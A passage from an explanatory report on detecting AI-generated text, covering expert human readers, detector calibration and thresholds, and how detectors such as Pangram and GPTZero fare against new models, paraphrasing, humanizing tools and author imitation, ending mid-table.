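The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each judge caught, then the percentage of human articles that the judge wrongly flagged. Each batch had 30 AI articles and 30 human articles, so one article is 3.3 percentage points.

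| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 | 97 / 7 |
| Reader 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 88 / 12 |
| Reader 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 59 / 2 |
| Reader 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 6 |
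| Reader 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 1 |
| Average reader | 93 / 3 | 94 / 10 | 95 / 4 | 79 / 3 | 74 / 7 | 87 / 6 |
| Majority of the five | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| Pangram | 100 / 0 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 10 | 99 / 3 |
| GPTZero | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 84 / 1 |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on one of 300 articles, when it judged an o1-pro article about the search for a hidden planet to be human-written. The vote did better than almost any single reader because the five made different mistakes and could outvote each other's errors.

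The vote also did better than nearly all the detectors. Binoculars caught 67% of the AI articles overall but only 2 of the 30 humanized ones. Only Pangram did about as well as the vote, in a version that its makers had trained on humanized text. It caught as many AI articles but wrongly flagged four human ones, while the vote flagged none. That difference could easily be luck, because if two equally accurate judges made four such errors between them, there would be a one in eight chance that the same judge made all four.

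### What the five readers noticed

Russell and colleagues drew up categories and had GPT-4o sort the readers' explanations into them. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Conclusions, formatting, tone and the names of people came up less often.

The readers who had failed in the first batch also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the practised readers looked for particular words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". The unpractised readers expected people to make fewer mistakes than machines, whereas the practised ones knew that people make more. Jakesch and colleagues had found the same error about grammar more than two years earlier, before ChatGPT. The unpractised readers also attributed any neutral tone to AI, so they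 flagged a lot of ordinary journalism.

The practised readers' clues were often very specific:

- AI articles described quoted experts as "noting" or "explaining" things, where journalists mostly write "says".
- Everyone in an AI article spoke in the same style, and it was the style of the article itself. In the paraphrased batch, quotations kept appearing in the same place, at the end of a paragraph.
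- Lists had three items, and conclusions were vague and cheerful.
- An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Only Reader 1 noticed this.

Paraphrasing backfired, as readers mentioned typical AI words in 88% of their correct explanations for the paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the plain GPT-4o ones. This is presumably because the model added more of these words each time it rewrote a sentence. Humanizing removed many of them, but the humanized articles still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than the human-written articles did.

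The readers' worst results also came from the clues they relied on. Reader 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. That worked while models wrote formally, but o1-pro used these features often, and Reader 3 caught only five of its 30 plain articles and none of the humanized ones. Reader 2 depended more than the others on a list of typical AI words and had never used Claude, which tends to use different ones. On the Claude batch, Reader 2 missed six AI articles and wrongly flagged nine human ones. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging human articles, usually because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

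These readers' errors fit their explanations, which suggests that the clues they cited did influence their verdicts. An explanation may not describe what produced a verdict, as with the chatbots that cited dates they hardly used.

Giving a model the written clues wasn't enough to reproduce the skill, at least with the models of 2024. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same guide to judge the articles with. The most successful version caught 78% of the AI articles overall but only one of the 30 humanized ones, and it wrongly flagged about 10% of the human articles. The 2026 models that Desai and colleagues tested judge far better without any such list.

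### How much the result proves

The paper's title refers to people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks, but the study tested a few people whom the researchers had chosen for their accuracy. After the first reader's success, the researchers recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds, all native English speakers who often used language models, had edited AI text and worked as editors or writers. These ten were first tested on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. The five who got at least four right moved on to the full first batch of 60 articles, and four of them met the requirement of judging at least 54 correctly.

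So only four of the ten people with the right background became "experts". The short test was hard, and some of the five who failed it might have done well on a full batch. Still, the study supports a narrower claim than its title, which is that some people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognizing the models' prose, and a test can find them. Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human performance, and the selection makes sense for that purpose. But a university can't assume that a lecturer who uses ChatGPT every day recognizes machine-written text as well as Reader 5.

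Selection also inflates the figures for the first batch, because that batch was the entrance test and the figures include only readers with at least 90% accuracy. In the other four batches, which are a fairer measure, the average reader caught 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones. Across all five batches, the figures were 87% and 5.6%, for a likelihood ratio of about 16. This is close to Judge A's ratio in the invented example, where AI had written a tenth of the essays and a third of Judge A's accusations were against innocent students.

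The readers also differed widely in reliability. Reader 5 caught 140 of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged two human ones, so a flag from Reader 5 has a likelihood ratio of 70, compared with about 7 for Reader 2. Both had passed the same test, so passing it didn't show how reliable either reader was. A reader's accuracy could also change from one batch to the next. Reader 1 made no false accusations in the second and third batches, then flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the last one, when the humanized texts had made everything look suspicious.

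The vote mislabelled none of the human articles, but there were only 150 of them, so by the rule of three its true false positive rate could be as high as 2%. That is more than 30 times the rate at which Pangram wrongly flagged old admissions essays. The vote may well be as accurate as Pangram or better, but showing this would take thousands of human texts, and five readers cost about $14 per article.

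The arrangement of the batches may also have given the readers help that a lecturer with one suspicious essay would not have. Each batch contained 30 articles by a single model, so readers could notice recurring patterns. It also contained a human and an AI version of every story. The researchers hid the titles to conceal this, but a reader who saw two articles about the mud that teams rub on baseballs could have guessed that one was AI and compared them.

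Finally, the human texts were all edited, professional American journalism, and the AI texts came from 2024 models. In the pilot study, the first five people also judged stories from Reddit, but the researchers dropped fiction because the differences were superficial, such as human authors typing in capitals and writing "u" for "you". None of the five practised readers judged student essays, personal statements or writing by people still learning English. Those writers may use "crucial" more often than the *New York Times* does, and the study did not test how often the readers would have mistaken their work for AI text.

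## Whether confidence matches correctness

A committee that hears a case seldom knows how often the reader in front of it is wrong. It hears how sure the reader is, and it may see a detector's report with a percentage and the words "high confidence". Three properties determine how much such statements are worth:

- accuracy, or how often the judge is right overall
- ranking, or whether the judge is right more often when more confident
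- calibration, or whether "90% sure" means right nine times in ten

Suppose a marker is right 80% of the time when she says she is 99% sure, and 60% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. She is poorly calibrated, but the verdicts she is surer of are more often right, so a committee that knew her record could adjust her stated confidence to match it. If her surest verdicts were wrong more often than the rest, her confidence would mislead the committee.

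### Readers

*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein and colleagues, 2024) tested novice and experienced teachers on a mix of AI-generated essays and essays by learners of English. Both groups were overconfident, according to the summary in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The novices couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but misjudged weak ones, apparently because they didn't realise that a model can also write badly. The accuracy figures are out of date, since both the models and teachers' exposure to them have changed.

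Milička and colleagues tested confidence in more detail. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds and told it to continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the model's continuation with about 100 words of the real one. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, each tried to pick the human text in 17 pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned the answer after every pair, and the other got its results only at the end.

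| | Feedback after each pair | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Change in the odds of being right for each step up in confidence | +9%, possibly by chance | −13% |

The groups with and without feedback were equally confident on average, but people without feedback were less accurate the more confident they were. When they rated their confidence 7, they were right less than half the time.

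One likely reason is that people trusted a false cue. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Readers without feedback relied on this assumption much more heavily. They also expected AI text to be formal and static, like an administrative document. A few of them were wrong almost every time, which requires a firm belief in a wrong cue. Nobody in the feedback group remained so consistently wrong.

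The clearest effect of feedback in the experiment was that it removed a harmful pattern. Among people who got feedback, accuracy rose with confidence, but the rise was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback makes confidence reliable. The 1-to-7 confidence scale also can't test calibration, because its ratings have no defined percentages.

Choosing between two texts is also easier than judging one. A reader given a pair knows that one text is AI-generated and only has to decide which seems more so, while a marker with a single essay has to decide how AI-like is too much. Chein, Martinez and Barone tested both in a 2024 study and found higher accuracy with pairs. If we assume that readers' impressions of human and AI texts follow two bell curves of equal width, 65.1% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts when half of them are AI-generated,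 and 55.4% to about 54%. A reader who is right 61% of the time is only about one and a half times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one.

The benefit of feedback fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs practice with known outcomes. But feedback didn't help the people who judged online profiles for Jakesch and colleagues. The AI-generated profiles predated ChatGPT and may have differed less from human ones. The Czech readers also saw both texts again with their correct labels, which makes the contrast easier to learn. Either difference could explain why feedback helped only the Czech readers.

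How often the Czech participants used language models made no measurable difference in either group. This doesn't contradict Russell and colleagues' results, because their practised readers had edited chatbots' prose as well as using chatbots often.

### What a score of 0.9 means

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". The number could be a probability, the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score that only resembles a probability. Pangram's percentage is the share of the text that the detector attributes to AI. As deBoer complains, many people read it as the detector's certainty, which Pangram reports in a separate label.

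Even a score that its developers intend as a probability is correct only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts, so that nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 are AI-generated. An AI text is then nine times as likely as a human text to get that score. For a different base rate, we have to multiply the odds:

odds that the text is AI = odds before seeing the score × s / (1 − s)

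where s is the score. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9. A score of 0.9 multiplies them by 9, which makes them 1 to 1, or 50%.

| Score, calibrated on an even mix | Chance of AI if AI wrote half the texts | If AI wrote a tenth | If AI wrote one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

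This correction works only if the score was already calibrated, and the score can be badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar kinds of text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained an open classifier on nine kinds of text, such as restaurant reviews and Reddit arguments, and tested it on a tenth. They did this ten times, leaving out a different kind each time. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% got a score within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but only 69% of these near-certain classifications were right. The classifier gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a score of at least 0.95, which marked them as almost certainly AI-generated.

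The detector's AUROC still averaged 0.93, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank AI texts above human texts. If human texts score 0.98 and AI texts score 0.9999, the ranking is perfect, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will conclude that all the texts are AI-generated.

The usual check is a reliability diagram. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematical writing, sorts the scores into eight ranges and compares the average score in each range with the share of texts there that are AI-generated. A single figure, the expected calibration error, sums up the gaps:

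ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − x_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in a range, N the total, y_b the share that are AI-generated and x_b the average score. On the developers' own test sets, the detector that read only plain text gave its lowest-scoring group of texts an average score of 0.001, but 3.2% of that group was AI-generated. These calculations weight human and AI texts equally, so they describe a base rate of 50%. The ECE also averages over all texts, so a detector with a low ECE can still be far off in a range that contains few texts, and a student's essay may fall in that range.

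### Pangram's calibration curve

Desai and colleagues plotted the share of documents containing AI prose at each level of Pangram 4.1's AI score and under each label. They conclude that Pangram is rarely wrong when it reports AI.

Pangram correctly classified 99.9% of the 11,689 fully human documents and 96.7% of the 16,149 fully AI ones. So roughly 15,600 of its "AI" verdicts were right and about a dozen were wrong. Its "human" verdicts were less reliable, and a little over 4% of them were wrong. In a class where AI wrote only a tenth of the essays, the same rates would make about 1% of the "AI" verdicts and 0.4% of the "human" ones wrong.

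Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on documents with human ideas and AI prose, so the curve leaves them out. The middle of the scale matters most for those documents. Pangram also uses intermediate scores for AI-assisted text, so a score of 0.6 isn't meant as a 60% probability. There is therefore good evidence for the ends of Pangram's scale but little for the middle.

The chatbots' estimates of how much of a text AI had produced aren't probabilities either. Desai and colleagues did ask for a confidence level when the task was to name the person who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more. Its confidence was therefore informative in that task, but the 87% figure combines guesses made at 25% with guesses made at 95%, so it doesn't show whether the model was well calibrated.

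### A threshold for Kazakh

On a new kind of writing, a detector can still generally score AI text higher than human text even though its old threshold no longer separates the two reliably. Ozaman (2026) found this with Kazakh in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*. Turnitin's AI detection doesn't cover Kazakh, while a company whose software Kazakh universities use advertises false positives "reduced to 1%". Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages published before ChatGPT, including encyclopedia entries, news and student essays, and generated AI passages with nine models.

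He trained classifiers on some of these texts and tested them on new topics. One of them, mDeBERTa, reached an AUROC of 0.998, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was much too low. He then reset the threshold using 391 human passages that the classifier hadn't seen in training, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%:

| Threshold | Human passages flagged | Human excerpts of 50 words flagged | AI text caught, models seen in training | AI text caught, unseen models |
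|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100% | 94.8% |
| Reset on local human text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 83.5% |

False accusations fell by about 90%, with almost no loss in performance on the familiar models. The classifier had flagged short human texts as AI partly because 18.5% of the AI passages in its training data had fewer than 120 words, compared with only 0.5% of the human ones.

Resetting the threshold doesn't help a detector that ranks passages badly. Ozaman also tried five public detectors trained on English. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and usually scored human text higher than AI text. With thresholds reset in the same way, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

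The repaired figure is itself uncertain because the threshold depends on about four unusual texts, one percent of the 391 passages. Ozaman calculates that a nominal 1% threshold set on a sample this size will usually have an actual false positive rate between 0.4% and 2.6%. He also judged only 33 of 52 sampled human passages to be sound. Some were broken or read like machine translation, so the rates may differ for clean student writing.

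### A passage and the essay around it

Pangram rated one 300-word section of an old Freddie deBoer post as 100% AI and the whole 5,000-word post as 100% human. DeBoer reports that both results were labeled "high confidence". At least one of the ratings must be wrong, because if the section was AI-generated, the whole post should have been rated about 6% AI.

One wrong label doesn't prove that a detector is badly calibrated, because a label that is right 99 times in 100 is wrong once. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can give opposite verdicts on a post and a section of it. Perhaps 99% of 300-word texts like the section are AI-generated and 99% of 5,000-word texts like the post are human. The other 4,700 words are extra evidence that could reasonably change the verdict. But a label calibrated on complete short texts doesn't apply to a passage that a critic has picked out of a long one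 because it sounds like AI.

Surrounding text can also hide AI prose. deBoer says he got Pangram to rate AI text as human by placing it inside human text, and the reverse. Las Vergnas found that sentences changed category when the text around them changed, even though their own wording didn't. Pangram 4.1 also rated a published article as 93% human although it openly quotes many ChatGPT passages, some of them in segments that Pangram classified as human with high confidence. These trials by two writers don't measure an error rate, but they show that a high-confidence label on a segment doesn't necessarily apply to every sentence in it.

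Short passages cause trouble for a simpler reason, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out for detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text. An average of a few tokens varies more than an average of many, so more short human texts will pass a fixed threshold by luck. If a threshold gives a false positive rate of 1% at length n₀, and the average human score doesn't depend on length, then at length n the rate is

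1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n / n₀))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Halving the length raises the rate from 1% to 5%, and a quarter of the length gives 12.2%.

Binoculars' average score for human text stayed constant as passages got shorter, but a threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. For a detector based on plain probabilities, the average human score fell as passages got shorter, so a threshold set the same way flagged only 1% of 10-token human passages. Even with the threshold reset to 5% false positives at 10 tokens, this detector caught only about 4% of 10-token AI passages.

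Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "insufficient evidence" at text lengths where it can't catch a chosen share of AI texts. When they set that share at 80%, the rule prevented all three open detectors they tested from giving a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. Their formula for predicting errors applies to detectors that average token scores, so it can't predict the errors of Pangram, which works differently.

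### Measuring calibration locally

A university that wants to know how a detector behaves on its own students' writing can test it:

1. Collect texts that people certainly wrote, of the same kind and length as the texts in question, such as essays from before ChatGPT.
2. Have current models answer the same assignments.
3. Run everything through one fixed version of the detector, in the file format that markers will use.
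4. Group the results by score or label, and calculate the share of AI texts in each group for several plausible base rates.

Markers can be tested on the same texts if they write down a probability for each one before seeing the answer. The answers then serve as training, and Milička and colleagues suggest adapting their software for teachers.

Detectors can differ greatly in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages archived before AI text was common, and it flagged two as AI-generated. The free Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of the same pages. A false positive rate measured for one detector therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even when both are called Pangram.

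An institution can also use old texts to limit false positives without knowing what the scores mean. The method is called conformal prediction, and Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied it to AI detectors. It compares the new text's score with those of m texts known to be human:

p = (1 + number of human texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

The institution flags the text if p is no greater than the false positive rate it will accept. Suppose it has 199 old essays, and only one scores at least as high as a new essay. Then p is 2/200, or 1%. If a human wrote the new essay and it is a typical member of the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks in the top two is 1%. This holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed. With m old essays, the smallest possible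 p is 1/(m + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 old essays.

Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. On one public collection, with the false positive rate limited to 0.5%, this raised the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 29% to 73%.

### Where the bounds fail

The guarantee requires that the new human text be exchangeable with the human texts used for calibration, meaning that their scores differ only by chance. Zhu and colleagues found higher false positive rates when they calibrated on a single genre, such as news, and tested on others. Calibrating on essays from before ChatGPT may also violate the requirement if students' writing has changed since.

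The limit on false positives applies to the average over the whole population, so the rate for some groups can be far higher. Janga and Zhan pooled encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews and set a 5% threshold for passages of 50 tokens. The detector based on plain probabilities flagged 13.2% of the human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection. A university could likewise meet a 1% limit overall while wrongly flagging a much larger share of its students who are still learning English.

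The limit on false positives also holds only on average over possible samples of old texts, so a threshold set from a small sample may exceed it. When Rajendhran and colleagues calibrated IdeaLens, they used only thresholds above which they expected at least 25 false positives. Even with 80,000 human documents, they went no lower than a false positive rate of 0.03%. By that standard, a university that wanted a rate of 0.1% would need 25,000 old essays.

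Checking several parts of one document raises the chance of a false flag. If each of the 17 sections in a post like deBoer's had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be 16%. Lopez (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, proves that two methods correct for this. One divides the permitted error among the checks. If the limit for the whole post is 1%, each of the 17 sections gets about 0.06%, which takes about 1,700 human texts to calibrate. The other compares the new document's highest score with the highest score from each old document. Lopez hasn't measured how much AI text either method would catch.

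Even a valid bound on the false positive rate doesn't determine what share of flags are correct, because that also depends on the base rate. The bound can also fail when markers run the detector only on essays that already look suspicious to them. The innocent students in that group aren't a random sample, because someone thought their prose sounded like AI, and the detector may respond to the same features.

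## Whether skill carries over to new models and altered text

A university can run its detector on old essays to learn how often it flags human writing. This doesn't show how much AI text the detector will catch, because that depends on which models students use, and companies release new ones every few months. The case for preferring a statistical rule to a human reader depends on a stable link between cues and authorship. If that link changes, a detector built for last year's models could miss most of this year's AI text even though its false positive rate stayed the same.

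### Twenty-three models

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. The versions, 14 from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded them into a new abstract, so most of the wording came from the model but the ideas were still human.

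They then trained classifiers to separate the originals from the rewrites, after putting both into the same plain typography so that curly quotation marks couldn't give the answer away. Each classifier's threshold flagged 1% of human abstracts that it hadn't seen in training. Only the choice of training rewrites varied:

| Rewrites used for training | Share of a version's rewrites caught |
|---|---|
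| The version itself | 99.9% (median of the 23 versions) |
| The version and the company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| Only the company's earlier versions | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only the company's first version in the study | At most 0.6% for OpenAI's versions from GPT-5 on, but 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third row describes the situation of a university or journal on the day a new model appears. Its detector usually still works. Classifiers trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3.8% of those by Meta's next model in the study, Muse-Glimmer, released in August 2026. They also flagged 1% of human texts, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 4 for Muse-Glimmer, little better than OpenAI's abandoned classifier of 2023.

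The detectors failed suddenly, at particular model releases, so a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. Detectors also failed on models older than the ones they were trained on. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which matters because people still use old models.

Skill often carried over from one company's models to another's of the same period. A classifier trained on text from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. When Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to name the company behind a text, the chatbots usually mistook Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. This may be because the developers of Kimi and Qwen trained them on output from the models they were mistaken for. A detector trained on the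 most popular models may therefore catch text from many others.

### Measuring the distance between two models

Nakajima and Mizuno thought that the explanation might be vocabulary. If two models favor the same words, a detector trained on one should catch the other. For each version, they pooled all its rewrites and counted how often each word appeared. Call the word frequencies of two versions P and Q, and the average of the two M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

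JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

where the sums run over all words w. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two versions have no words in common. Imagine two models whose only words are "shows" and "reveals". If one picks "shows" 60% of the time and the other 40%, the JSD is 0.03. If they pick it 80% and 20% of the time, it is 0.28.

Across the 253 possible pairs of versions, detection rates tended to be lower when the JSD was larger (rank correlation −0.85), and this relationship held after controlling for the time between releases. The detectors missed only two versions, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabularies differed most from that of their company's nearest earlier version. A much simpler detector, which looked only at which words each sentence contained, also failed on both, catching 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

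Anyone with a sample of a new model's writing can calculate its JSD from older models' writing without training anything. A high JSD could be an early warning that a detector needs retesting. But two collapses are too few to set a threshold, and the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary caused them.

### Many detectors or one

An institution could try to keep up by training detectors on each new model. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways to do this with all 23 versions. The union runs each abstract through 23 specialized detectors and flags it if any of them does. The pooled design trains one detector on a mixture of all the versions' rewrites.

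| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Rewrites caught (median version) | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, each detector allowed 1% false flags | 11.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Union, with 1% allowed for the whole screen | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The first union falsely flags about one human abstract in eight. The rate would be about 21% (1 − 0.99²³) if the 23 detectors made their mistakes independently, but they often wrongly flag the same abstracts. Each new model adds another detector and a few more false flags, so an institution that kept every detector at its original threshold would accuse more innocent people each year.

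The pooled detector, by contrast, misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it trained on some of them, while a classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer alone misses under 3%. Giving the pooled detector far more training data didn't solve this, and some of the resulting detectors missed most rewrites by models whose text they had trained on.

Setting one threshold for the whole union looks like the best of the three approaches for deciding whom to accuse, since it flags only slightly more human abstracts than the pooled detector and misses half as many of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts. But it still needs rewrites from each new model, which an institution lacks in the first weeks after a release.

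### Pangram on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent abstracts to Pangram 3.3.2, the company's standard version until its retirement on September 30, 2026. Pangram labeled 4,999 of 5,000 human abstracts as fully human and one as fully AI-generated. With one error in a sample of this size, the underlying false positive rate could be as high as about 0.11%.

Pangram missed a far larger share of the rewrites than of the AI texts in other audits, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human. The share missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Weighting their results by field gives an average of about 32% across all the models. By field, the share was 45% in the health sciences, 33% in the life sciences, 31% in the physical sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

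The results support the paper's warning only in part. GPT-5 was one of the two models that defeated the home-made detectors, but Pangram caught it more easily than any other model. Pangram had most of a year to adapt to GPT-5 before releasing version 3.3, whereas version 3.3.2 was already in use in June 2026, two months before Muse-Glimmer came out. But a model's newness can't fully explain Pangram's misses, because they had no significant relation to release date.

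Even where Pangram missed most of the AI text, a flag was still strong evidence that a text was AI-generated. Pangram flagged about 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and 0.02% of human abstracts, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. That ratio is very rough because it rests on one false flag. A "human" verdict was much weaker evidence. In an even mix of human abstracts and Muse-Glimmer rewrites, about 44% of Pangram's "human" verdicts would be wrong.

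### Imitating one author

The models in that study had a human text to work from, whereas Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested detectors on text that models had written from scratch. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one passage in the author's style after seeing samples, and one on the same topic from a prompt of a few words. The detectors were the versions on sale in June 2026.

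| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, fiction, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitations missed, blogs, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitations missed, science, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors reliably identified plain AI text from spring 2026. They missed imitations more often, mostly in scientific writing, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as catches would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

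Scientific writing may be hardest because its conventions leave a writer fewer choices, so a model's choices differ less from a person's. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts are also scientific writing, which may be one reason Pangram did badly on them.

Training a model further on one writer's work helps its output evade detectors much more than showing it a few samples does. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared excerpts of up to 450 words, written in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors by 2024 models and by people with a master's degree in creative writing. When the models worked from instructions and examples, Pangram caught 97% of their excerpts and GPTZero 91%. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on a single author's complete works, Pangram caught 3% and GPTZero none. Neither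 flagged any of the human excerpts.

The study also asked 28 readers with the same kind of degree to compare pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without telling them which was which. They strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models. After ChatGPT was trained further on the author's work, they preferred its excerpts for both style and quality. This doesn't measure how well they could detect AI, because they were choosing the better text rather than guessing who wrote it. But their dislike of the prompted excerpts had risen with Pangram's scores. Clichés explained part of that link, and the further training removed most of them.

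Sadasivan and colleagues had suggested that human and AI text might become nearly indistinguishable when AI imitates a particular person. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because the detectors had not been trained on this kind of text. Classifiers that had not been trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites also labeled them as human, but a classifier trained on them caught 97%.

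### Edited text and rewriting tools

Most people who use a chatbot on their own draft want clearer sentences. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash improved each abstract and also wrote a new one from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero classified all the versions at a threshold of 0.5.

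For the 306 older abstracts, the results were:

| | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract improved by the model | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after a commercial rewriting tool | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a greater risk of punishment than deliberate disguise. Their figures support this, but the "honest" editing was fairly heavy, because the prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes and didn't limit the model to correcting grammar. Many universities would forbid such editing. Where a university allows it, a detector could correctly flag AI wording even though the writer had broken no rule, and a committee couldn't tell from the score alone whether an offence had occurred.

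Weaker edits are harder to catch even when a classifier was trained on the model that made them. In a smaller test with about 500 abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers caught a median of 97% of rewrites by the model they had trained on, but 76% when the prompt asked the model only to improve the text's clarity and coherence. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in *C-HAT-Bench*, which tested 17 publicly available detectors on Chinese text. One detector, BLOOMZ-3B, had an AUROC of 0.998 on text that models wrote from a bare task description, but only 0.67 on human text they had rewritten lightly and 0.63 on human text they had rewritten thoroughly.

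The evidence on whether rewriting tools defeat detectors is contradictory. Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one tool in 2025, and Pangram missed at most 5% of them. Karr and colleagues used a different tool, and Pangram 3.2 missed nearly everything. The Decoder reports the company's own figure for Pangram 4, which caught 98.83% of texts from 13 common tools. These tests used different tools, detector versions and kinds of text, and their results will soon be out of date because the makers of both the tools and the detectors keep updating them. The tool Karr and colleagues used made abstracts longer and their vocabulary more repetitive, but they didn't check whether the meaning stayed the same. That matters because an abstract that misstates the findings is of little use to a cheat, even if it escapes detection.

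### Near-perfect audits and frequent misses

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a study of AI text in books, cites a held-out evaluation of Pangram 3.3, meaning one on texts kept out of its training. It gave a false negative rate of 0.14%. On the rewritten PNAS abstracts, Pangram 3.3.2 missed over 200 times as many. Both figures can be right, because the texts were different:

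| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | Fully AI texts missed | Imitated or rewritten texts missed |
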